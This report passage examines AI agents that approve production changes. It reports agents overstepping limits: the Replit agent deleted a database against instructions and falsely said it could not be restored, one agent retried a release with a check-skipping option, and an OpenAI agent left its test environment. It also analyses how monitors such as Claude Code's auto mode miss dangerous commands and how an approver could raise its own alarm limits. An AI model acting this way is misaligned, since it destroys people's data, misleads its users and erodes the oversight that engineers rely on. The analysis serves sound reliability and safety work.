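If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended in early June, and it is unclear whether Amazon extended them. By then, its leaders were arguing against routine human approval. "We're not huge fans of human-in-the-loop," Brandwine told The Register in June (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). Brandwine would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it.

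*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo to engineers that Amazon published in October. In the memo, Amazon tells engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. It also admits that some of its measures of AI use, such as the number of tokens (units of text) a team's models process, are deeply flawed and could do harm if teams treat them as targets. In February, Rosner-Uddin had reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

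AWS announced no end date for the peer review it made mandatory after the Kiro incident, so the requirement probably still applies. The retail measures may well have lapsed.

### Whether Amazon is typical

Other companies' agents have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes. As in the Kiro incident, the agent's permissions allowed an action that nobody wanted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from production ones.

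Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, agents have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and have tried to restructure a production database. In another case, a release failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check, in effect overruling an approver.

These cases show that other companies have the problem too, but not how common it is. DORA, which runs the best-known surveys on the subject, estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases. In 2025 it again linked AI use to less stable releases, but also to faster delivery. DORA belongs to Google, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to find that they make releases less stable. But like DORA's surveys on change approval, these show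 only correlations.

Company records are more mixed. In the Reuters figures for Meta, code changes rose by 220% in a year and major incidents by 40%. If every incident had come from a code change, the rate per change would have fallen by more than half (1.40 / 3.20 = 0.44). AI tools may therefore increase outages mainly by increasing the number of changes. It remains uncertain whether an AI-written change is riskier than a comparable human one.

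### How much a human signature is worth

Sign-off would probably have helped with Kiro, because a second engineer asked to approve deleting and rebuilding a live environment would have seen the danger from the request alone. It is less likely to have helped with the outdated wiki, because the reviewer would have needed to know that the advice was wrong. A senior engineer might have known, which is the best argument for having senior engineers do the sign-off.

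But senior engineers have limited time. Suppose one of them signs off changes for eight colleagues who each make two a day, and spends 10 minutes on each change. That takes 2 hours and 40 minutes a day. If AI tools triple the amount of work to review, roughly as they did at Meta, it takes eight hours. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, although Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

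Under this kind of load, people may approve changes out of habit. Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they eventually miss a real one. People who approve an agent's actions over and over do a good job at first, then an "okay job", and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

Better data on this come from Claude Code, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

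A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment, provides stronger evidence of carelessness. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

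Fatigue explains only part of this, because testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%. If a second person checked each command independently and also missed 86.4% of the dangerous ones, the two together would miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864).

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and wants customers to let it run longer without interruption. A colleague reviewing a production change would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has run the same experiment on production changes.

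People seem to push back more on bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Users who reject a plan presumably often prefer a different design, but they have to read the plan to disagree with it. A company would therefore get more from asking someone to approve one plan to rebuild an environment than from asking them to approve 50 individual commands.

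Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn the safeguard off. By summer 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests.

### A model in place of the human approver

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a model to decide whether the agent may run a command. It became the default for individual and team customers in August 2026. Edits to files inside the project and actions that only read information go ahead automatically. The model checks everything else in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is no, it reviews the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

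The model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it to make a bad decision. When the model blocks a command, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

| What Anthropic tested | Cases | Share the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (March) | 52 | 17% |
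| Artificial attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks devised with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements (August) | Not given | 7% |

In the March tests, the model also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. This kind of false rejection does little harm, since it usually requires only another attempt.

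The 17% figure is the most relevant to the Kiro incident because it comes from real agents that went too far while trying to help. It is also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In the direct comparison, the model did far better than the testers, blocking 800 commands that they approved and letting through only 6 that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or just under 90%, compared with 89% for the model alone. Also requiring approval from somebody who isn't paying attention therefore makes almost no difference.

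Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because another model graded the harm.

Auto mode might not have stopped Kiro. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, as when it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. An engineer's instruction to do whatever it takes to repair a service could similarly be mistaken for permission to delete it. The model also doesn't see the results of the agent's earlier commands, so it may not detect that an environment the agent calls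 a test is live. Auto mode lets companies add fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting production environments, that would not depend on either judgement.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that found a miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks, partly because edits to project files never reach the approving model. Exempting these edits is reasonable for ordinary code, which people can review before its release, but riskier for files that define servers and networks if a pipeline applies them automatically.

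Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production. Given how its own testers performed, this advice is sound only if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them properly. Amazon could keep reviews that rare if it required them only for deleting a whole environment, but probably not if it required them for every AI-assisted change its junior engineers make.

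## AI agents that work on the systems they run on

Kiro, the coding tool involved in Amazon's December 2025 outage, now has an agent that investigates faults in Kiro. The agent reaches its language model through the service it investigates, so a bad enough fault would presumably stop the agent too. Anthropic and OpenAI also use their models to help run the systems those models run on. An AI that approves changes to its own infrastructure might be unavailable during an outage it is needed to fix, and some of the changes it approves could alter how it judges later ones.

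### Agents that investigate their own service

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the agent at Kiro. The Kiro team runs the path that carries every chat request from Kiro's apps to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. When an alarm fires, a program starts an agent session, and the agent works out whether the fault is real, what broke and who is affected.

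At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses from one model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, narrowing the cause to a bug or a capacity problem and recommending a next step. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a shortage of capacity for a whole model. The agent matched each error to the part of the service that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated units. That finding led to the discovery of a latent bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

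The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts, and it waits for an engineer to tell it whether to pass the problem to another team or address the bug. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. That share is a poor measure of risk, because about 6 calls in a 200-call investigation would still change something, and one bad change can cause an outage. Read-only access is a better safeguard because it blocks changes to the infrastructure whatever the agent decides.

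In a March 2026 conference talk titled *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, answered no. He rated Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

Palcuie's best example of the first comes from New Year's Eve, when requests to one Claude model began to fail. Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images and noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 created the same way. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported a bug and investigated no further.

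The second problem appears when Anthropic's servers lose a cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. The servers then have to process the text again, and on Palcuie's graphs the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time he asked about such a graph, Claude said that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers, when the remedy was to fix the cache. Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times. He said that writing the correction into Claude's instructions helps with this fault, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with cause in other situations. He also expected new colleagues to believe Claude's explanation.

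In this case Claude was recommending more capacity for Claude. The mistake need not reflect self-interest, since a model that misreads two rising lines would probably do the same with a shop's servers. But an approver prone to the same mistake would approve the extra servers and leave the fault in place.

Newer models may interpret such graphs better. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a Claude agent that is the first to respond when the company's build and test systems fail. Half of its first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and at its quickest the agent has identified the root cause within 4 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that some first analyses are wrong but doesn't give the share.

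### How OpenAI lost access to its own systems

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours because of a change that people had made to improve reliability. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains the cause in detail.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, or groups of servers, which it manages with software called Kubernetes. The servers that answer users can mostly work without their cluster's control plane. But programs in the cluster used DNS to find each other, and DNS needed the control plane.

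Engineers released a new telemetry service, which collects measurements, to monitor the control planes better. Its configuration made every server send requests to the control plane, and these took more work to answer in larger clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of servers sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane. The engineers had tested the service in a cluster that was too small to show the problem. They had also checked its processor and memory use, but not the load it would put on the control plane.

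The failure stayed hidden at first because each server kept copies of recent DNS answers, which expired over about 20 minutes. The change took only 29 minutes to reach every cluster, so much of the release was over before users noticed anything. If the engineers had released the change to one large cluster and waited half an hour, they would probably have seen the fault in time.

Alarms fired at 3:13 p.m., and by 3:16 the engineers knew the cause. To fix the problem, they had to remove the telemetry service, which they could do only through the control planes that it had overwhelmed. Like Facebook's engineers in 2021, they first had to regain access to the systems they needed to repair. To do so, they shrank clusters, blocked some requests to the control planes and added servers to handle the rest. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

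The engineers identified the cause in three minutes but needed another 80 to repair the first cluster, so an AI that diagnosed the problem instantly would have saved only three minutes. OpenAI did not yet have break-glass (emergency) access to the control planes and promised to build it.

### When the approver is down

If an AI running on OpenAI's clusters had been required to approve every change to them, engineers would have needed its approval to remove the telemetry service. But the AI couldn't have answered without DNS, which depended on the control plane, and the control plane couldn't recover until somebody removed the service.

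A company therefore has to decide in advance what happens when an approver doesn't answer. If silence counts as a refusal, a broken approver blocks its own repair. If it counts as approval, every change goes through unchecked during an outage, when engineers are in a hurry and the system is fragile, and anyone who can crash the approver can bypass it. Treating silence as a refusal is usually safer, provided that engineers have an emergency route that works without the approver.

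How often they need this route depends on where the approver runs. Suppose a service is down for 10 hours a year and its approver is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the two fail independently, they are down together for about 36 seconds a year (10 hours × 0.001). If the approver runs on the service, they are down together for all 10 hours.

A backup model from a different company doesn't necessarily solve this. Kiro's agent sends its most ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. That may improve its judgement, but Amazon hosts all the models Kiro offers. If the three models' answers travel over Kiro's own service, one fault could make all three unavailable. A backup approver needs its own servers, network route and login system. Somebody should also occasionally turn off the main approver to check that the backup works without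 it.

An approver that comes back online during a repair can also hinder the engineers, for instance by rejecting an emergency change because it looks unusual.

### When the approver is worse than usual

An approver that gets worse at its work but keeps answering as usual is harder to notice than one that stops working. Claude Code declined in this way in spring 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes.

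| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test |

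Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems, and many of its staff used a different version from the one customers had. The second change had passed automated tests and several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug.

InfoQ (2026) describes how such a decline can appear in one user's records. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. An approver with the same problem might read fewer of the surrounding files before deciding, but its answers would look no different, and it might report the same confidence as before.

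The approver would have trouble noticing its own decline. Claude couldn't compare its reasoning in April with its reasoning in February, and the second change deleted part of the record it would have needed. A company could test the approver by submitting harmful changes that cannot take effect, but this is a poor way to detect small declines. If an approver normally stops 90% of these test changes, the company would have to submit about 1,800 before an update and 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 87%. About 30 each time would be enough to detect a drop to 60%. Regular testing can therefore detect a badly damaged approver, but could easily miss a decline as small as the 3% that Anthropic measured.

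### Four kinds of change that affect the approver itself

Agents can affect their own work through changes to their capacity, their permissions, the monitoring that judges them, and their model or instructions.

Capacity means the computing power available to the agent. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was resizing groups of processors to match demand during its own launch. If a model removes too many processors, its later decisions come slowly or not at all. This risk is mostly ordinary, because engineers can see the delays and restore the processors. The shortage is harder to notice if the system copes by giving the model less time to reason. Anthropic's first change had a similar effect, although the company made it to shorten waits, not to cope with a shortage.

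Changes to an agent's permissions affect how much damage its later mistakes can do. Suppose an agent that can release changes to only 5% of users approves a new role for itself that covers everyone. If delaying a change costs $100 and an outage for all users costs $1 million, the highest chance of an outage it should accept falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000, but the agent is no better at judging changes than before. Its permissions also need firm limits because agents can act outside the environment their developers intended. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

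Monitoring determines which mistakes people notice. At Anthropic, Claude studies the first few days of data from a new service and suggests how to adjust its alarms, which is useful because people often set alarm limits badly. It also decides, using written criteria, whether an alarm can wait until morning. But suppose an AI that approves changes can also set the alarm limit. Out of 1,000 changes it approves, 8 push a service's error rate to 3% and 2 push it to 10%. With an alarm limit of 2%, the AI's record shows 10 failures. If it raises the limit to 5%, the record shows only 2. A company that gave the AI more freedom because of its improved record would be rewarding it for raising the limit.

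An agent could do this while trying to be helpful. It sees every false alarm but rarely sees the faults that a higher limit would hide, so its evidence will tend to favour raising the limit. One of Anthropic's sample rules calls an engineer if errors stay above 2% for more than five minutes, except during a known release. The exception avoids false alarms, but a bad approval is most likely to do harm during a release, so a company with this rule would need separate checks at those times.

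The fourth kind of change alters how the approver judges. A company might replace the approver's model, rewrite its instructions or add to the notes it reads. After each incident, Anthropic's agent writes what it learned in a file, which it reads at the start of every new investigation. One entry contains the good advice to look at measurements before forming a theory. But if the agent had recorded one of the times it mistook a lost cache for a capacity problem, the file would lead it to expect a capacity problem next time, and a second mistaken diagnosis might then seem to confirm the first.

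Kiro's agent also carries corrections into every future session. Somarouthu admits that the software collecting them once accepted whatever text was pending. Engineers review the longer playbooks the agent drafts. Palcuie likewise asks colleagues not to share postmortems Claude has written until a person has reviewed them, and his team has Claude mark the passages it is unsure about.

### Why the last three differ from ordinary risk

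If an approver wrongly allows a change to its own permissions, monitoring or instructions, the mistake affects every later decision until somebody finds it. A wrongly approved change to a shop's checkout page leaves all three unchanged, so the fault can still be caught and the approver's next decision is no worse.

Suppose an approver lets through 10 harmful changes a year and monitoring stops 9 of them before they cause an outage. Letting through one more harmful change of this kind adds at most one outage. If the approver instead lets through a change that weakens the monitoring so that it stops only 5 of the 10, outages rise from 1 a year to 5, and their cause becomes harder to find.

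A bad instruction can prevent its own correction. An approver that has learned to treat a certain alarm as noise may reject a change that restores the alarm, because the change has no purpose under its current instructions. These failures can happen even when an approver is trying to do its job well, so a company would need safeguards even if it were certain that its approver didn't want to avoid oversight. An approver that did want to avoid it would be a further danger.

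People cause these problems too. Engineers adjust the alarms on their own services, write their own procedures and ask for more access than they need. But they don't all change how they work at once, so a colleague who still does things the old way may notice that something is wrong. An update to a model or its instructions can reach every copy of the approver on the same day.

It isn't always obvious which of these groups a change belongs in. In 2024, OpenAI's engineers added monitoring, which reduced capacity. Anthropic's engineers meant to make idle sessions restart faster, but they damaged Claude's memory of its own reasoning. An approver that sorted changes by stated purpose would have put both in the wrong group.

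### Whether one model can check another

When one AI reviews another's change, the reviewer is useful only if it notices things the writer missed, because the harmful changes that reach it are mostly ones whose writer didn't see the harm. Suppose half of all harmful changes come from a misunderstanding that the writer and reviewer share, and the reviewer misses 10% of the rest. It will then miss 55% of all harmful changes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Adding a third copy of the same model as a second reviewer only lowers this to about 50%.

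In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several pairings on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, which a reviewer could correct but not run. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

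When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed 3 and broke 3. Codex improved its own programs but made Claude's worse, fixing 3 and breaking 13. In this test, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was different from the writer. An approver that could only accept or reject changes wouldn't break working code this way, but it might reject some of it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to the approver's task, because the reviewers only had to find errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using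 a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Studies of other tasks suggest that models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. If that holds for reviewing changes, a company that buys the best models to write and review its changes may get less independent reviews than it expects.

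In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. Human forecasters usually fall between 0.1 and 0.3, but the comparison is loose because those figures come from earlier research on different questions. If two approvers were each wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors were as correlated as the models' forecasting errors, both would be wrong in about 8% of cases. With a correlation of 0.2, both would be wrong in about 3%, and with no correlation, in 1%.

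Majority voting among models doesn't remove errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell from the votes which one was right.

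It is less clear whether related models share more errors than unrelated ones. In the 2025 study, two versions of Meta's Llama model agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built from the other. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same model had 52% of their findings in common, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked 15 small models to estimate quantities, did not find that models from the same family made detectably more similar errors than other models. Song's task is closer to reviewing a change, so using another company's model for the second review probably does help. None of these studies tested changes to live infrastructure, where the most important facts may be missing from the code.

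Models also make the same mistake if they all lack the same information, and switching to another company's model doesn't supply it. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the related code they needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was only one bug, and Anthropic already knew about it, but the result shows that a model can catch a bug that a closely related model misses. Anthropic has since begun giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

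## Which changes an AI could approve, and on what evidence

A lack of information contributed to most of the outages described so far, whether a person or a program approved the change. The table compares nine of these outages with Meta's RADAR, the largest published record of approval by AI.

| Case | What changed | Who or what approved it | What the approver could see | Spread before people noticed | Undoing it |
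|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command on the backbone | An audit tool with a bug | Not disclosed | The whole backbone | About six hours, mostly spent getting access and finding the fault |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | A new telemetry service | Engineers | Results from a small test cluster | Much of the fleet | Over four hours, because the change had disabled the repair route |
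| Google, June 2025 | A quota policy with blank fields | Not disclosed, possibly nobody | Not disclosed | All regions, in seconds | 40 minutes in most regions, nearly three hours in a large one |
| AWS, October 2025 | An old DNS plan, which a clean-up job then deleted | A program's check | Which plan was newest when it started | One region's main database address | Over two and a half hours by hand, with later failures until the afternoon |
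| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions, which altered a data file | Engineers for the permissions, nobody for the file | The permissions but not the file | The whole network | About three hours, mostly spent finding the cause |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | An internal testing tool turned off | Engineers following a standard procedure | The procedure and its past success | The whole network, in a minute | About 25 minutes |
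| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | An environment deleted and recreated, according to the Financial Times' sources | No second person | The request alone would have shown the danger | One service in one region | 13 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A program that deleted customers' address blocks | Code reviewers and tests | The steps a customer would take | A quarter of the blocks, in 50 minutes | Just over six hours in total |
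| Microsoft, July 2026 | A gateway update with a latent defect | Load tests | Results mainly from weaker machines | Worldwide, for over three months | Rollback failed, so engineers wrote a new update |
| Meta's RADAR | 331,720 code changes | Mostly a risk score, a language model and tests | The code, its risk score and test results | Usually limited by staged rollout | Usually by reverting the change |

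### What the outages have in common

In most of these cases the change looked sound, but the approver didn't know the production conditions it would run under. Google and Cloudflare probably had the missing facts on record, so an approver able to search those records might have found them. At Microsoft, only a further load test could have supplied the missing fact. In Kiro's case, however, the danger was visible in the request itself.

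Most of the changes were easy to undo in principle, but engineers spent hours finding the cause of the failure or regaining access to systems that the change had cut off. A change that is normally reversible may therefore be irreversible for several hours once it has gone wrong.

The table can't show how often approval works. The same approvers may have judged thousands of similar changes correctly, and only the RADAR row gives the number of approvals. Except perhaps in Kiro's case, no AI decided to let the harmful change through, so the outages show the problems an AI approver would face but not how well it would handle them.

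### Sorting changes by what happens if the approval is wrong

The cases suggest sorting changes by four properties, including reversibility and blast radius. Reversibility matters because detecting a fault helps much less if nobody can repair the damage. A change is reversible only if engineers can restore the earlier state and still reach the systems they need for the repair. Blast radius limits how much harm a mistake can do if nobody stops it.

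How fast a change spreads matters relative to how fast people or alarms can react. Cloudflare's February program deleted about 22 address blocks a minute, so an alarm that stopped it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about 110 blocks instead of 1,100. No alarm could have done the same in December, because the setting had reached every server two minutes before the first alarm fired.

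The last property is whether the change affects oversight, including the approver's own permissions, monitoring or instructions. This matters because a mistake there also affects later decisions.

A company should treat a change according to its worst property and not the average of the four. Cloudflare's December setting was easy to reverse and had nothing to do with oversight, but it spread instantly and disrupted over a quarter of the company's traffic. Here is how six changes come out:

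| Change | Can engineers undo it? | Blast radius | Speed of spread | Effect on oversight | Suitable approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a log message | Yes | One program | Staged | None, unless an alarm searches for the old words | AI |
| Cutting a database timeout from 5 seconds to 200 milliseconds | Yes, in minutes | Every customer, through the shared database | Staged, but retries can affect other machines at once | None | AI, if the rollout also monitors the database |
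| A new quota policy for all regions | Yes, but more slowly than it does harm | All regions | Seconds | None | AI, once the company can release it region by region |
| Deleting a column from a customer database | Only from a backup | Everyone whose data it holds | Immediate | None | A person, after a test of the backup |
| Raising the alarm limit used to judge the approver | The setting, but not the faults missed meanwhile | Every later approval | Immediate | Direct | A person who doesn't depend on the approver's record |
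| A routing command for the whole backbone | Only if they can still reach the routers | Every data centre | Seconds | May cut off monitoring and the approver | A person, with a fixed limit on how much can go offline |

The change to the log message is the easiest to approve. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's language model counts added logging, formatting and comments as signs of safety. An approver should still search for alarms that depend on the old wording.

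For the quota policy, a staged release matters more than whether the approver is a person or an AI.

Some commercial tools sort changes differently. The documentation for cubic, an AI code reviewer, lists small configuration edits among the changes that can skip human review, and leaves infrastructure and security to people. That is reasonable for a setting that affects one program, but a small configuration edit can also be an infrastructure change, as the timeout is. Cursor's *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers* describes a tool that estimates the blast radius from the diff and the surrounding code. Neither method necessarily shows whether the release will take four days or four seconds.

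It would be safer for fixed rules to sort changes by the route they take into production. Any change that goes through a system that doesn't roll changes out in stages would count as instant and global, whatever the approver thought of it. The UK's Ministry of Justice is building a related system for its cloud platform. Its *OPA Auto Approve* describes fixed policy rules that check the Terraform plan, which lists the resources a change would create, alter or delete, and so contains information that the edited lines may not. An AI approver that also read the plan would know more about a change's effects, while the rules would still determine which changes it could approve.

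### When AI approval is cheaper

After sorting its changes, a company still has to work out whether human review of a particular class is worth its cost. It can do this by comparing what each approver's mistakes would cost. Let r be the share of changes that are harmful and L the average loss from one that gets through. Let a be the share of harmful changes the AI misses, h the share a human misses, and C the cost of the human's time and the delay.

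If the AI approves, the average loss per change is r × a × L. If a human approves, it is r × h × L, plus the cost C. The AI is therefore cheaper when

r × L × (a − h) < C

The inputs in the following examples are illustrative, not measurements. For routine code changes, suppose that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful one costs $100,000, and the AI misses 10 percentage points more of them than a human does:

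1/10,000 × $100,000 × 0.1 = $1

Human review would prevent an average of $1 of damage per change, but ten minutes of an engineer's time costs about $17 at $100 an hour, not counting the delay. The AI should therefore approve these changes even though it is the worse reviewer. With the same r and a − h, human review would pay for itself only if a harmful change cost more than about $1.7 million.

Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 backbone commands is harmful and that a harmful one costs $500 million:

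1/1,000 × $500,000,000 × 0.1 = $50,000

At the same hourly rate, that would pay for 500 hours of review, so a person should examine every such command. A better model wouldn't soon change this, because halving the gap between the AI and the human would still leave $25,000.

Reducing the loss has a much bigger effect. If a fixed limit confined a bad command to one part of the network and kept the damage to $100,000, human review would be worth only $10 a command, and the AI could approve most of them. A company that wants AI to approve more should therefore usually start by improving how it rolls out changes and limits their damage.

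The rule leaves out the delays an AI itself causes when it holds back many harmless changes. A company should subtract these from C. The rule also leaves out the knowledge of the system that human review spreads, which is hard to quantify.

The rule also assumes that a company must choose between the two approvers. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the paid testers missed 86.4% and the model missed 11%, so a − h was about −0.75 and a company following the rule would choose the AI however large the loss. But the testers refused 6 of the 1,053 commands that the model had let through, or about 0.6%. If people caught the same extra share of the harmful backbone commands above, adding human approval would be worth about $2,850 a command. So an inattentive second approver who stops few extra harmful changes may still be worth having when one mistake costs $500 million.

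### Measuring what each approver misses

The hardest quantity to measure is a − h, the share of harmful changes the AI misses minus the share human reviewers miss. A company might test its AI on past outages, but the reviewers missed every harmful change that passed human review and caused an outage, so h is 100% on those changes by definition. An AI that caught a tenth of them would look better than the reviewers, even if it missed most of the harmful changes they routinely catch.

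A fair test needs changes that are known to be harmful and haven't been selected this way. Engineers could write them, and the AI and human reviewers would judge them without knowing which changes were harmful. If humans missed 40% and the AI missed 50%, each would need to judge about 390 harmful changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with 14 harmful changes a year would take about 28 years to collect that many, so it would have to invent most of them, and invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

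Records of real approvals measure the share of approved changes that cause an incident, which is roughly r × a, so a long clean record may mean only that few harmful changes were submitted. That is good enough for a narrow class such as log messages, as long as the class stays the same. Adams and colleagues report that Meta also requires a runbook to have landed a minimum number of diffs, but they don't give the number. The 3/n rule can turn such a number into an upper limit on the incident rate. If the company later widened the class to include timeouts, r would rise and the old record would be of little use for estimating the new incident rate.

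For the backbone command, a company can't wait for enough harmful examples or a long enough clean record. The evidence would have to come mainly from simulations, drills, and proof that a fixed limit works when the approver is wrong.

### When one mistake repeats thousands of times

The cost rule uses averages, so it treats 100 failures spread over ten years the same as 100 failures in one afternoon. This matters more for AI than for people, because many copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day.

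Suppose a company runs three copies of a service so that customers notice nothing if one fails. Each copy needs a configuration change, and each approval has a 1% chance of letting through a fatal error. If three people approve the changes and their mistakes are independent, all three copies fail in one case in a million. If one model approves all three and makes the same mistake each time, they all fail in one case in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often, even though the average number of broken copies is 0.03 either way.

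Batches of similar changes cause a related problem. At Meta, one runbook can land up to 2,000 diffs a day. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 near-identical edits, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them are harmful, in which case each causes a $100,000 loss. If a − h is again 0.1, human review is worth $1 per edit and costs $17, so under the rule nobody should read them.

However, the batch taken as one decision could lose $200 million, and human review of it is worth $2,000. Reading all 2,000 edits would cost about $33,000, still too much. But an engineer could spend an hour reviewing the agent's instructions and a few of the edits for $100. That is worth doing if it finds even a tenth of the shared mistakes that reading everything would find. Meta's one-time approval of fixed programs works similarly.

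The company could also land 20 of the edits first and wait. If the mistake shows up quickly, the loss falls from $200 million to $2 million. The saving might be even greater, because 2,000 simultaneous failures would leave engineers competing for the same tools and colleagues.

### What the rules require

Regulated companies have to consider more than cost. Public companies in the US must assess their controls over financial reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), and their auditors follow a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. Under that standard, *AS 2201*, a company's controls can't count as effective if they have even one material weakness, and a material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material error. So a company that wants an AI to approve changes to its accounting software must satisfy its auditor that the control is sound, even if the AI has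 a clean record.

Auditors check separation of duties. KPMG cites a study of companies whose controls had failed an audit, in which IT problems were the most common issue for the first time and inadequate separation of duties was another reason for failure. Meta avoids the issue by keeping code covered by SOX out of RADAR, and Adams and colleagues explain that such code requires human judgement.

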